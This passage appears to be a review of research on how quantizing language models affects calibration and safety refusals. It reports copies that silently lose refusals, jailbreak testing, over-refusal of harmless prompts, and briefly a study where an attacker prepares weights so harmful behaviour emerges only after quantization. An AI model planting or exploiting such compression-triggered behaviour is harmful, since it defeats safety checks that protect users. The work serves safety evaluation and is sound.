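Temperature can't change which token ranks first. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) confirms this by rescaling fixed logits to five temperatures, which changed only the size of the probability errors and left the token flips the same. Adjusting the temperature therefore doesn't help software that always picks the most probable token.

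Correcting a compressed copy to match the original does not calibrate it. If the original is 97% sure of answers that are right 57% of the time, the matched copy will be just as overconfident. Calibration needs questions with known answers. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.181 on multiple-choice questions. A simple formula was fitted on half of the questions to convert each answer's entropy into a chance of being right, and it reduced the error on the other half to 0.032. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, the error fell from 0.212 to 0.073 with entropy alone and to 0.021 when the formula also used the top probability and the top margin.

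### Whether a second copy can find the mistakes

*One Model, Two Precisions* also tests whether disagreement between two copies of a model reveals wrong answers, using 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy answers each question, and the disagreement score is one minus the probability that a copy with fewer bits assigns to that answer.

The study evaluates each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, so a useless score gets 0.5. For the smaller model, the 8-bit copy's own entropy reached 0.682 and the best disagreement score reached 0.684, a difference that chance could easily explain. Combining disagreement with the usual confidence measures added 0.009 over entropy alone (95% interval 0.002 to 0.015). For the larger model, the combination added 0.003, and the true gain could be zero.

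The disagreement score mostly repeated the information in entropy (rank correlation 0.83). Copies with random noise added to their weights did about as well as rounded copies, so the signal isn't specific to quantization. The score failed at 3 bits because the 3-bit copy was close to guessing and disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers.

Asking the 8-bit copy the question again with the options reordered worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.732, but it required reading about a third more data from memory than running the 6-bit copy.

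When the smaller model handed its most uncertain 20% of questions to a larger, stronger one, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.9% with questions selected by entropy, 54.7% by disagreement and 56.7% by the reordered options. But the extra pass requires more memory traffic than the handovers. With the same total memory traffic as the reordering method, a system using entropy could hand over 51% of the questions and reach 61.3% accuracy.

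*Precision on Demand* (2026) describes a similar handover within a single model, which switches to more bits at steps where it is uncertain. The choice of uncertainty measure matters. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the top margin is zero and the entropy is 0.69. If a hundred tokens have 0.01 each, the margin is still zero but the entropy is 4.6. A rule based only on the margin would treat these steps alike, although the model is choosing between two clear candidates only in the first.

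## Do quality scores show whether refusal survives compression?

Compression can also change whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb or write a phishing email. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, and a model's refusal rate is the share it refuses. If a compressed model's quality scores hold up, its developers may assume that its refusals do too, and shorten or skip safety tests.

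*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that before Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B to be a chat assistant, the model had a perplexity of 6.14 on Wikipedia text and scored 50.3% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam about safe and unsafe behaviour. The chat version had a perplexity of 7.23 and scored 62.6%. The training that improved the safety score also made the model slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, so compression could undo some of that training without raising perplexity.

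Their compressed copies, however, show little sign of such a hidden loss. Wee and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of the chat model to 4 bits, which is much harsher than rounding the weights alone.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Average of 11 ordinary tests | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
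| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0 | 54.8 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Plain rounding | 118.39 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| Wee and colleagues' method | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

Among the six standard methods, higher perplexity nearly always came with a lower safety score, although the researchers describe the two as "decoupled". Only their own method, which they designed to protect safety, breaks the pattern. SafetyBench is also an exam, so anything that harms a model's general exam performance will lower its SafetyBench score. Testing whether a compressed copy still refuses requires sending it harmful requests.

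### Fifty-one copies of six models

Kadadekar did this for 51 combinations of model and format. The six models were Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion, Mistral-7B, and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Each came in up to seven GGUF precisions, from 16 bits down to 2. There were also 4-bit copies, five in AWQ format and six in GPTQ.

Every copy answered 735 quality prompts, including summaries, code and general questions. Kadadekar scored the answers for coherence and for similarity to a reference answer, using BERTScore, which estimates similarity in meaning with a small neural network, and ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences. Perplexity was not one of the quality measures. Another 468 prompts tested safety with harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing), TruthfulQA, and BBQ, a test for social stereotypes.

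Kadadekar calculated how quality and safety measures correlated across each model's copies. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. Copies with higher BERTScores, for example, tended to refuse more often in three models and less often in three others. Because the direction varies by model, quality scores can't serve as a general guide to safety.

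This result is weaker than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all six would have the same sign only one time in 32. About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore have mixed signs by chance. Each correlation also rests on fewer than ten copies, and Kadadekar says that the individual values have little statistical power. The split is evidence against a strong link that holds in every model, which the shortcut needs, but it doesn't show that better quality makes some models less safe.

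### Where quality held and refusal fell

Kadadekar found nine individual "hidden-danger" copies, in which quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. A tenth copy just missed the quality limit.

| Copy | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
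| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GGUF 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GGUF 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B, GGUF 2-bit (near miss) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the nine are among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. Quality and safety both collapsed in the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a quality check would have caught those. The remaining two, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B, apparently passed. The GGUF copies did far better. At 4 bits and above, none changed its refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, as measured by the model that judged the answers, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies in the popular Q4_K_M format.

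Kadadekar's rule counts quality as having held even when it rises by 8 points. If the rule had required BERTScore to stay within 2 points of the original's in both directions, as an equivalence test does, four of the nine copies would have failed, including the three that lost the most refusal. The other five lost between 12 and 23 points of refusal with almost no change in quality, so they are the clearest evidence against the shortcut.

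The gains in quality also raise doubts about what caused the drop in refusals, because rounding weights to 4 bits should not bring a model's answers 8 points closer to the reference answers. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp, then added the AWQ and GPTQ copies in a later round that used two other programs. If the programs wrapped the requests in different chat templates, a small model might stop refusing for that reason alone. Measuring refusal rates for the 16-bit models in those same programs would settle the question. Until then, the difference between GGUF and the other two formats could be partly due to the software.

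The measured losses also depend on how refusals are counted. The losses in the table seem to come from software that looks for refusal phrases. A separate score comes from a language model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, that reads each answer. For one Mistral-7B copy, the two refusal rates differed by 65 points. By Gemma's labels, no 3-bit copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, which would take the 3-bit Llama off the list. The largest losses, up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, remain under either method.

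Kadadekar checked Gemma's labels with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with Gemma on 91.1% of the AdvBench answers but only 73.8% of the TruthfulQA answers. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. Both judges are language models, and no person checked the labels. The study also covers only single-exchange conversations in English, with models of up to about 7 billion weights. Lee and colleagues, and Kurtić and colleagues, found that small models lose the most accuracy at 4 bits, so larger models may well keep more of their refusals.

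### Looking for a cheaper warning

Measurements inside the model might reveal a loss of refusal that quality scores miss. Kadadekar tried four on the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ versions, and three showed nothing useful. Two were the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer and the drift in its calibration. The third drew on earlier research, which found that a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests differ mainly along one direction, and that refusal depends on this direction. In every compressed copy, even those that had stopped refusing, the direction was almost the same as in the original (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical). The activations along it may become too weak to trigger a refusal, a possibility Kadadekar leaves for later work.

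In the fourth measurement, neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But the ratio was about the same in the copies that lost their refusals as in those that kept them, so it didn't predict which copies would lose them.

A check on the wording of refusals worked better. Models often start their refusals with the same few words, and the copies that had lost refusals tended to vary these openings more. Kadadekar combined four features into one score:

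$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$ after compression, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. The features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 points, and refusals grew by 68 tokens on average. The copy scored 0.43, which is in the high-risk band.

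With a cutoff of 0.10, the score flagged all ten dangerous copies for direct safety testing and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies. Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using these same copies. Refitting the weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but Kadadekar did not test the features or cutoff on new data. A simpler rule, testing every AWQ and GPTQ copy and every GGUF copy below 4 bits, would also have caught all ten and cleared 22. The wording score also saves little work, because calculating it requires the copy's answers to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals.

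### When only the working memory is compressed

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed only the KV cache of eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They counted the requests that the 16-bit model refused and the compressed version did not. The WildGuard classifier labelled the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

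They conclude that low-precision caches can destroy refusal "silently", while perplexity stays close to normal. Their tables support this for only a few models. For each model, the table below shows the highest precision (out of 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits) at which it lost more than a tenth of its refusals on the 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Cache precision | Perplexity, original → compressed | Refusals lost | Refusal rate, original → compressed |
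|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 5.22 → 5.37 | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 bits | 3.70 → 4.08 | 10.6% | 72.7% → 72.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | 5.30 → 6.66 | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | 5.54 → 27.4 | 43.7% | 96.9% → 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 6.86 → 62.1 | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | 10.02 → 99.6 | 50.0% | 98.1% → 49.2% |
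| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 bits | 6.43 → 1,634 | 58.1% | 93.1% → 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 7.73 → 2,589 | 91.8% | 99.0% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 bits | 3.71 → 9,941 | 98.4% | 98.8% → 1.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2 bits | 4.59 → 18,068 | 87.2% | 94.8% → 12.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 6.52 → 44,985 | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% |

Whenever a model lost 40% or more of its refusals, its perplexity had risen about fivefold or more, so anyone checking perplexity would have rejected that version. Qwen-2.5-7B had begun losing refusals by 6 bits, but its perplexity was already 1,803 at that point.

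The main example of a silent loss is Mistral-7B at 4 bits, where perplexity rose by 3% and the model stopped refusing 50 (15.2%) of the 328 requests it had refused before. But the overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, because the compressed version also refused about 44 requests that the original had answered. McNemar's test gives no evidence of a real fall (p ≈ 0.5). In the terms used for answer flips, the churn was 18% and the shift was close to zero. The lost refusals still matter to someone who relied on them, but the compressed Mistral is not clearly less safe overall. Mixtral also lost about 40 refusals and gained about 40.

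Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example. Its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points while its perplexity rose by about a quarter. Most people would investigate a perplexity rise that large, though they might not expect the model to lose almost a fifth of its refusals.

Perplexity can also rise sharply while a model keeps most of its refusals. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.43 to 30.96, yet it lost only 1.7% of its refusals, and its refusal rate on AdvBench went up. But on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous, it wrongly refused 30.4% of them, up from 7.6%. Measuring refusals only on harmful requests would have made this version look safer than the original.

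One result does concern a setting that companies use. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with the cache stored as 8-bit floating-point numbers. One version of this format uses three bits for a number's digits and the other uses two, with the rest storing its sign and scale. Of the 99 requests that the 16-bit model refused, the model stopped refusing 7 with the three-bit version and 30 with the two-bit version. With a simulated 8-bit cache of evenly spaced values, the loss was only 0.2%, so knowing that a cache is 8-bit reveals little about safety unless the format is also known.

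### A mixed record since 2024

Studies of how compression affects safety have disagreed from the start. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used a broad set of trustworthiness tests. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), it found that quantization was generally safer than pruning and that Llama-2 models kept or improved their fairness scores at 4 bits and above. According to Kadadekar's summary, *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024; not the Xu of the KV-cache study) argued that perplexity is a poor stand-in for safety after compression.

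Later results are also mixed. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues (2024) found heavy quantization made models easier to attack, while moderate quantization could make them more resistant to jailbreaks. Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that models quantized with GPTQ and AWQ resisted attacks designed on other models better than the originals did, but were more vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantization can weaken safety training, and that the method mattered more for small models than for large ones. According to Xu and colleagues, *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found consistent safety losses across 66 quantized versions.

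These studies all concern accidental damage, but Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that an attacker can prepare a model's weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

Results from Al Hakim and colleagues' own audit can support both sides. They compressed three chat models with five methods and sent them harmful requests in three languages. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from the original, the 4-bit AWQ copy and the 4-bit GPTQ copy, in that order.

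| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 → 80.6, 78.7 | 15.2 → 9.6, 6.9 | 31.9 → 24.7, 15.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.1 → 87.7, 87.0 | 81.3 → 80.2, 74.5 | 81.4 → 77.6, 72.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.9 → 93.7, 93.4 | 50.9 → 45.3, 43.9 | 57.1 → 56.0, 55.8 |

If tested only in English, two of the three models would have appeared to lose nothing. In Korean and Arabic, every 4-bit copy did worse than its original, and the GPTQ copy of Llama gave half as many safe answers in Arabic as the original did. One possible reason is that these methods usually tune on English text. Another is that developers do less safety training in other languages, so the models start with a smaller safety margin.

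The safety measures also give conflicting results. The GPTQ copy of Llama fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on the SafetyBench exam, about the same score as the two ruined copies in Wee and colleagues' study. But on a set of requests that a model should refuse, it gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the original. This copy would therefore fail a safety check based only on the exam but pass one based only on harmful answers.

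### Why the method and the model matter

Part of the disagreement comes from how many channels share a rounding step size. A few channels with very large values, like those in the activations that SmoothQuant rescales, can make a shared step size too coarse for the rest. If a model's refusals depend on the other channels, coarse rounding erases the refusals, and giving smaller groups of channels their own step size restores them.

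In Xu and colleagues' tests on the KV cache, copies compressed to the same number of bits could differ greatly in safety. Using a separate step for each group of 64 channels cut the share of refusals that Gemma-2-9B lost at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. The same change hardly helped Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, where the loss fell from 90.3% to 88.2%, but keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced it to 1.9%. KIVI, which uses finer steps by design, cut Llama-3.1-8B's loss at 2 bits from 58.1% to 17.6%.

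The models differ because refusal seems to depend on different parts of each. Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits. Rounding Qwen's first layer removed 69% of its refusals on a small set of prompts, while no single layer of Gemma removed more than 5.4%. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each removed more than 10%. They also state that the parts of a model behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the rest, but this figure rests on an assumption about how weak the refusal signals are, not on a measurement.

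The number of bits explains some differences that researchers attribute to the type of method. Al Hakim and colleagues found that "dynamic" methods, which set part of the rounding while the model runs, were steadier than "static" ones, which fix it in advance. Both dynamic methods used 8 bits, while two of the three static methods used 4. The third, SmoothQuant, also used 8 bits and was almost as steady as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen.

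SmoothQuant did fail completely on Gemma-7B. The compressed model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two of the tests scored every answer as harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues recognised the problem and left this model out of their conclusions. The 4-bit cache version of Qwen-2.5-7B may be a similar case. WildGuard counted refusals for only 10% of the harmful AdvBench requests but for 97% of XSTest's harmless questions, and with a perplexity of 45,000, the model is unlikely to give useful help with anything. Badly damaged models can make the loss of safety look larger than it is, so safety tests need a separate label for nonsensical answers.

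## Does distance from the original predict changes in refusal?

KL divergence and total variation detect changes that accuracy and perplexity miss, so they might also better predict when a compressed model will stop refusing harmful requests. But publishers usually average them over ordinary text, while refusal depends on a few tokens in replies to an unusual kind of request.

### How an average hides a lost refusal

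A chat model largely settles whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its reply, a finding that Kaya takes from Qi and colleagues (2025). Suppose that compression badly disturbs the first 4 tokens of a 200-token reply, with a KL divergence of 1.0 at each, and leaves the other 196 tokens at 0.01. The average is

$$\frac{4 \times 1.0 + 196 \times 0.01}{200} \approx 0.03$$

The llama.cpp documentation gives almost the same average for the popular 4-bit format of Llama 3 on Wikipedia text, so it would not seem alarming. Yet a change in word probabilities at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer if its KL divergence is about 1. For example, the divergence is about 1 when the original gives a refusing word a probability of 0.95, the copy gives it 0.30, and one other word has the remaining probability in both models.

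High percentiles can reveal these changes only if the test text includes enough replies to harmful requests. The four disturbed tokens are 2% of this reply, so its 99th percentile would reveal them. If only one reply in a hundred answered a harmful request, they would be 4 tokens in 20,000, and even the 99.9th percentile could miss them. Wikipedia articles contain no such replies.

A large distance on harmful requests might not change refusals either, because some refusals have more room for error than others. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in quantized models, applies to refusal the same noise model that *The Vulnerability Window* uses for reward models. Under this model, at most 0.13% of decisions flip if every gap between refusing and answering is at least three times the typical error, but up to 16% can flip if the gaps are only as large as the typical error. The models in *QuantiBias*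 kept refusing openly harmful requests at low precision, while their answers to open-ended questions became more biased. This would fit wide gaps for the harmful requests and narrow gaps for the open-ended questions. The same KL divergence could therefore leave refusals of openly harmful requests intact and change the replies to borderline ones.

### Two opposite changes at 4 bits

Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya wrote the plan for each test before collecting the data, but kept it in a private repository, not a public registry. Each comparison gave the original and the compressed copy the same prompts and used McNemar's test for paired data to check whether the refusal rate had changed.

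The study used two settings. In the first, the reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, and the study tested whether the model would continue. In the second, the model began its own reply to harmful requests that people had disguised to get past its safety training. A language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. All models picked the most probable token at each step.

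The 8-bit copies were the null comparison. In the first setting, between 65% and 93% of their replies differed from the original's somewhere in the text, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. The overall rates moved by about a point or less, which chance could explain. At 4 bits, the labels changed about twice as often, on 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of the prompts. Even these figures are not far from the variation between two randomly sampled runs of the same 16-bit model, which disagreed on 15.1% of the prompts for Qwen2.5 and 18.9% for Llama.

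The table shows the change at 4 bits in the share of replies that complied, in percentage points. Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 were significant.

| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Model begins the reply | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Qwen2.5's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in the 4-bit copy. On 68 prompts only the 4-bit copy produced harmful content, and on 33 only the original did. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which copy wrote which reply, and weighted the results to represent all the prompts. By these labels the rise was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies reached the study's length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge often counted those as harmless. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its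 size.

Llama complied with 45.0% of the disguised harmful requests at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied on 13. The copy isn't clearly safer, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the same disguised style (15.2%, up from 9.5%). It refused plain harmless requests about as often as the original did. The comparison on harmless disguised requests was unplanned, and its p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for multiple tests, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

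On the 200 disguised requests Kaya used for development, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often than the original. On 400 held-out requests, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction.

### Errors of the same size in other patterns

A 4-bit copy is the original's weights $W$ plus a rounding error $E$. Compression could change refusal because any error that large has a similar effect, or because of the particular pattern of $E$. To separate these explanations, Kaya made 16-bit copies with other errors. Seven had errors the same size as $E$: three with $E$ shuffled within each group of 64 weights, three with random noise matched to $E$ row by row, and one with the sign of $E$ reversed ($W - E$). Two more had $E$ at half and double strength.

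Kaya also measured how much log-probability each copy lost per token when it predicted the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. This loss is the rise in log-perplexity on text the original wrote, so it roughly approximates KL divergence on harmless text. The next table shows this loss and the change in compliance in the setting where each model had shifted.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5: likelihood loss | Qwen2.5: change (points) | Llama: likelihood loss | Llama: change (points) |
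|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error, sign reversed | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit error | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Double the real error | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |
| Average of the six random errors | 0.164 | +0.4 | 0.066 | −1.1 |

The random errors reduced the models' likelihood more than the real error did, but on average they barely changed compliance. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated change in compliance. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from the original on its own, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. Behaviour also changed almost in proportion to the size of the error.

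Distance is a poor guide to changes in refusal partly because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, while the change in behaviour grows in proportion to it. In the table, halving Llama's error cut the likelihood loss to about an eighth, but the drop in compliance was still more than half as large as before. A loss of 0.005 raises perplexity by only 0.5%, yet this copy's compliance rate was 5.8 points lower (p = 0.002). Reversing a small error also leaves KL divergence nearly the same but reverses its effect on compliance, so the distance can't show whether the model will refuse more or less.

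The six random errors varied widely in their effects. For Llama, the changes in refusal ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the real copy is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5, the real copy is 2.8 standard deviations away. Kaya's intervals for the difference between the real and random errors account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random draws, so they may overstate how unusual the real error is. Llama's three shuffled copies also averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real change.

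The safer reading is that each error of this size affects refusal in its own way. Each 4-bit file has one such error, so different files of the same model can behave differently. The refusal rate of an AWQ copy of Qwen2.5 shifted by 4.8 points, nearly as much as that of the ordinary 4-bit copy, but the rate of an AWQ copy of Llama hardly shifted. The popular Q4_K_M format changed the labels on 15.8% of the prompts for one model and 11.5% for the other, but it didn't shift either model's refusal rate significantly.

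Lost likelihood did not predict changes in refusal across formats either. Qwen2.5 lost the most likelihood in the 4-bit floating-point format MXFP4, at 0.265 per token, but its rate of harmful replies fell by only 0.7 points. In the ordinary 4-bit format, Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models, but its behaviour changed the most.

These results come from three small models and one reply per prompt. The judge was itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen2.5 family. Kaya didn't calculate KL divergence on the harmful prompts, so the experiment is evidence against using distances measured on harmless text to predict changes in refusal, but a distance measured on harmful prompts might still work.

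### Random noise in other studies

Other researchers have added noise to models to see how firmly they hold on to their safety training, and their results seem to conflict. According to Kaya, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that random changes to the weights leave average safety intact up to a certain size. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report that light noise in the weights or activations can substantially weaken safety behaviour. They measure fragility by how much a safety loss $f$, which is low when the model behaves safely, rises on average under random noise $v$ of strength $\rho$:

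$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[f(\theta + \rho v)\big] - f(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The formula averages over many draws of noise, so any effect that reverses when the noise reverses cancels out, and effects of this kind dominated in Kaya's copies. A model could therefore have a low average fragility even if one 4-bit file of it refuses much less often than the original. Liu and colleagues didn't match their noise to the error of any quantizer, and we can learn little about compression from noise much larger than a rounding error.

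Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random noise with real 4-bit error in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*. According to Kaya, they looked at the margins of the model's first token and found that a noise model predicted too few flips. They also found that the model lost the refusals where the original's preference for refusing was weakest. The second finding supports the margin explanation, but the first limits its use for forecasting.

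*The Vulnerability Window* reports a similar gap. Its noise formula slightly overpredicted flips in reward models, but it underpredicted them in two of six settings where chat models acted as judges. For one 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted flip rate was 23.6% and the measured rate was 37.6%. Some of those flips occurred at margins three to five times the typical error, where random noise would almost never cause one. A forecast of refusal based only on margins and noise could also predict too few flips, which would make a copy look safer than it is.

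### Compression together with sampling

Kaya used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but most people sample when they run chat models. Compression can weaken a refusal without changing the top token. Suppose the original begins a refusal with probability 0.95 and the copy with 0.80. With greedy decoding, both models refuse every time, but at a temperature of 1, compression raises the share of replies that don't begin with a refusal from 5% to 20%. A test with greedy replies would miss this change, although the KL divergence between the two models at that token would be about 0.09.

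In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models at 16 bits, in an 8-bit GPTQ format and in a 4-bit AWQ format, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies.

At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before compression, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This fits the idea that compression first removes the refusals that were weakest to begin with. Higher temperatures made individual decisions much less stable in the vulnerable models, sometimes with little change in the average rate. Prasad and Pal's measure of this instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1. The combined effect of compression and higher temperature was mostly no larger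 than the sum of their separate effects.

Prasad and Pal's results are more reassuring than Kadadekar's, where AWQ copies of three small models lost between 16 and 62 points of refusal. Prasad and Pal used only one method at each precision, so their data can't separate the effect of the method from that of the number of bits. Kaya's results suggest that other 4-bit files of the same nine models could give different results. A lower success rate for harmful requests is also not always an improvement, because the model may refuse more harmless requests too, as the 4-bit Llama did.

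An unchanged average can also hide many changed answers in related behaviour, such as social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of bias questions. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Most of the switches happened where the model was uncertain.

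### Measurements taken on harmful prompts

Several studies have used a more targeted measure, the change in signals inside the model when it is about to reply to a harmful request. So far, none of these signals has reliably predicted what the model then does.

Kaya measured how far each copy's activations moved along the direction linked to refusal, on the prompts used in the behavioural tests. The real 4-bit errors moved Qwen2.5 towards complying and Llama towards refusing, as expected. But several other copies of Qwen2.5 moved almost as far without becoming more compliant. The correlation between this movement and the change in compliance was −0.44 across 15 copies of Qwen2.5 (p = 0.10) and −0.54 across 14 copies of Llama (p = 0.047).

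Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) details the internal measurements that Kadadekar described. One was the entropy of the first token, which measures the model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply to a harmful request. Both the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the smallest Llama lost more than 60 points of refusal, but entropy rose slightly in the AWQ copy (by 0.07) and fell in the GPTQ copy (by 0.39). An alarm triggered by higher uncertainty would therefore have missed the GPTQ copy's loss of refusal.

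The test had little chance of finding a useful signal, though. It covered only 11 quantized copies, and Banterhearts labelled nine of them dangerous, including two copies of Qwen2.5-7B that are missing from Kadadekar's published list. With nine copies in one group and two in the other, an exact two-sided rank test can reach p < 0.05 only if the groups don't overlap. The reported correlations also compare each signal with Kadadekar's score for the wording of refusals, not directly with the loss of refusal.

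Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tried a more elaborate measure. Just before the model replied, they identified the words its internal layers were closest to producing and counted those about danger or refusal. Their recognition score is the chance that a harmful prompt produces a higher count than a harmless one that sounds alarming. A second score subtracts any tendency towards words of compliance on the harmful prompts. They compared both scores with the model's actual replies to 313 harmful requests. The table leaves out two models that other developers had altered to weaken or strengthen safety.

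| Model | Recognition score, 16-bit → 4-bit | Change in second score | Harmful replies, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% |

The second score worsened in all four models, but none gave more harmful replies, and the share of refusals rose slightly in each. Harmful replies from Qwen3-1.7B fell only from 64 to 59, well within chance. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that greater compliance with dangerous requests is the main weakness of quantized models, but their own behavioural results don't support that. The score might reflect a weakness that harder requests would expose, but they haven't tested this.

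### The forecast nobody has demonstrated

The nearest thing to a forecast that carries over to new models comes from Xu and colleagues, who compressed the KV cache. They take the layer where rounding does most harm to refusals, round it once with a single step size and once with a separate step for each channel, and compare the refusals lost:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate steps}}{\text{refusals lost with one shared step}}$$

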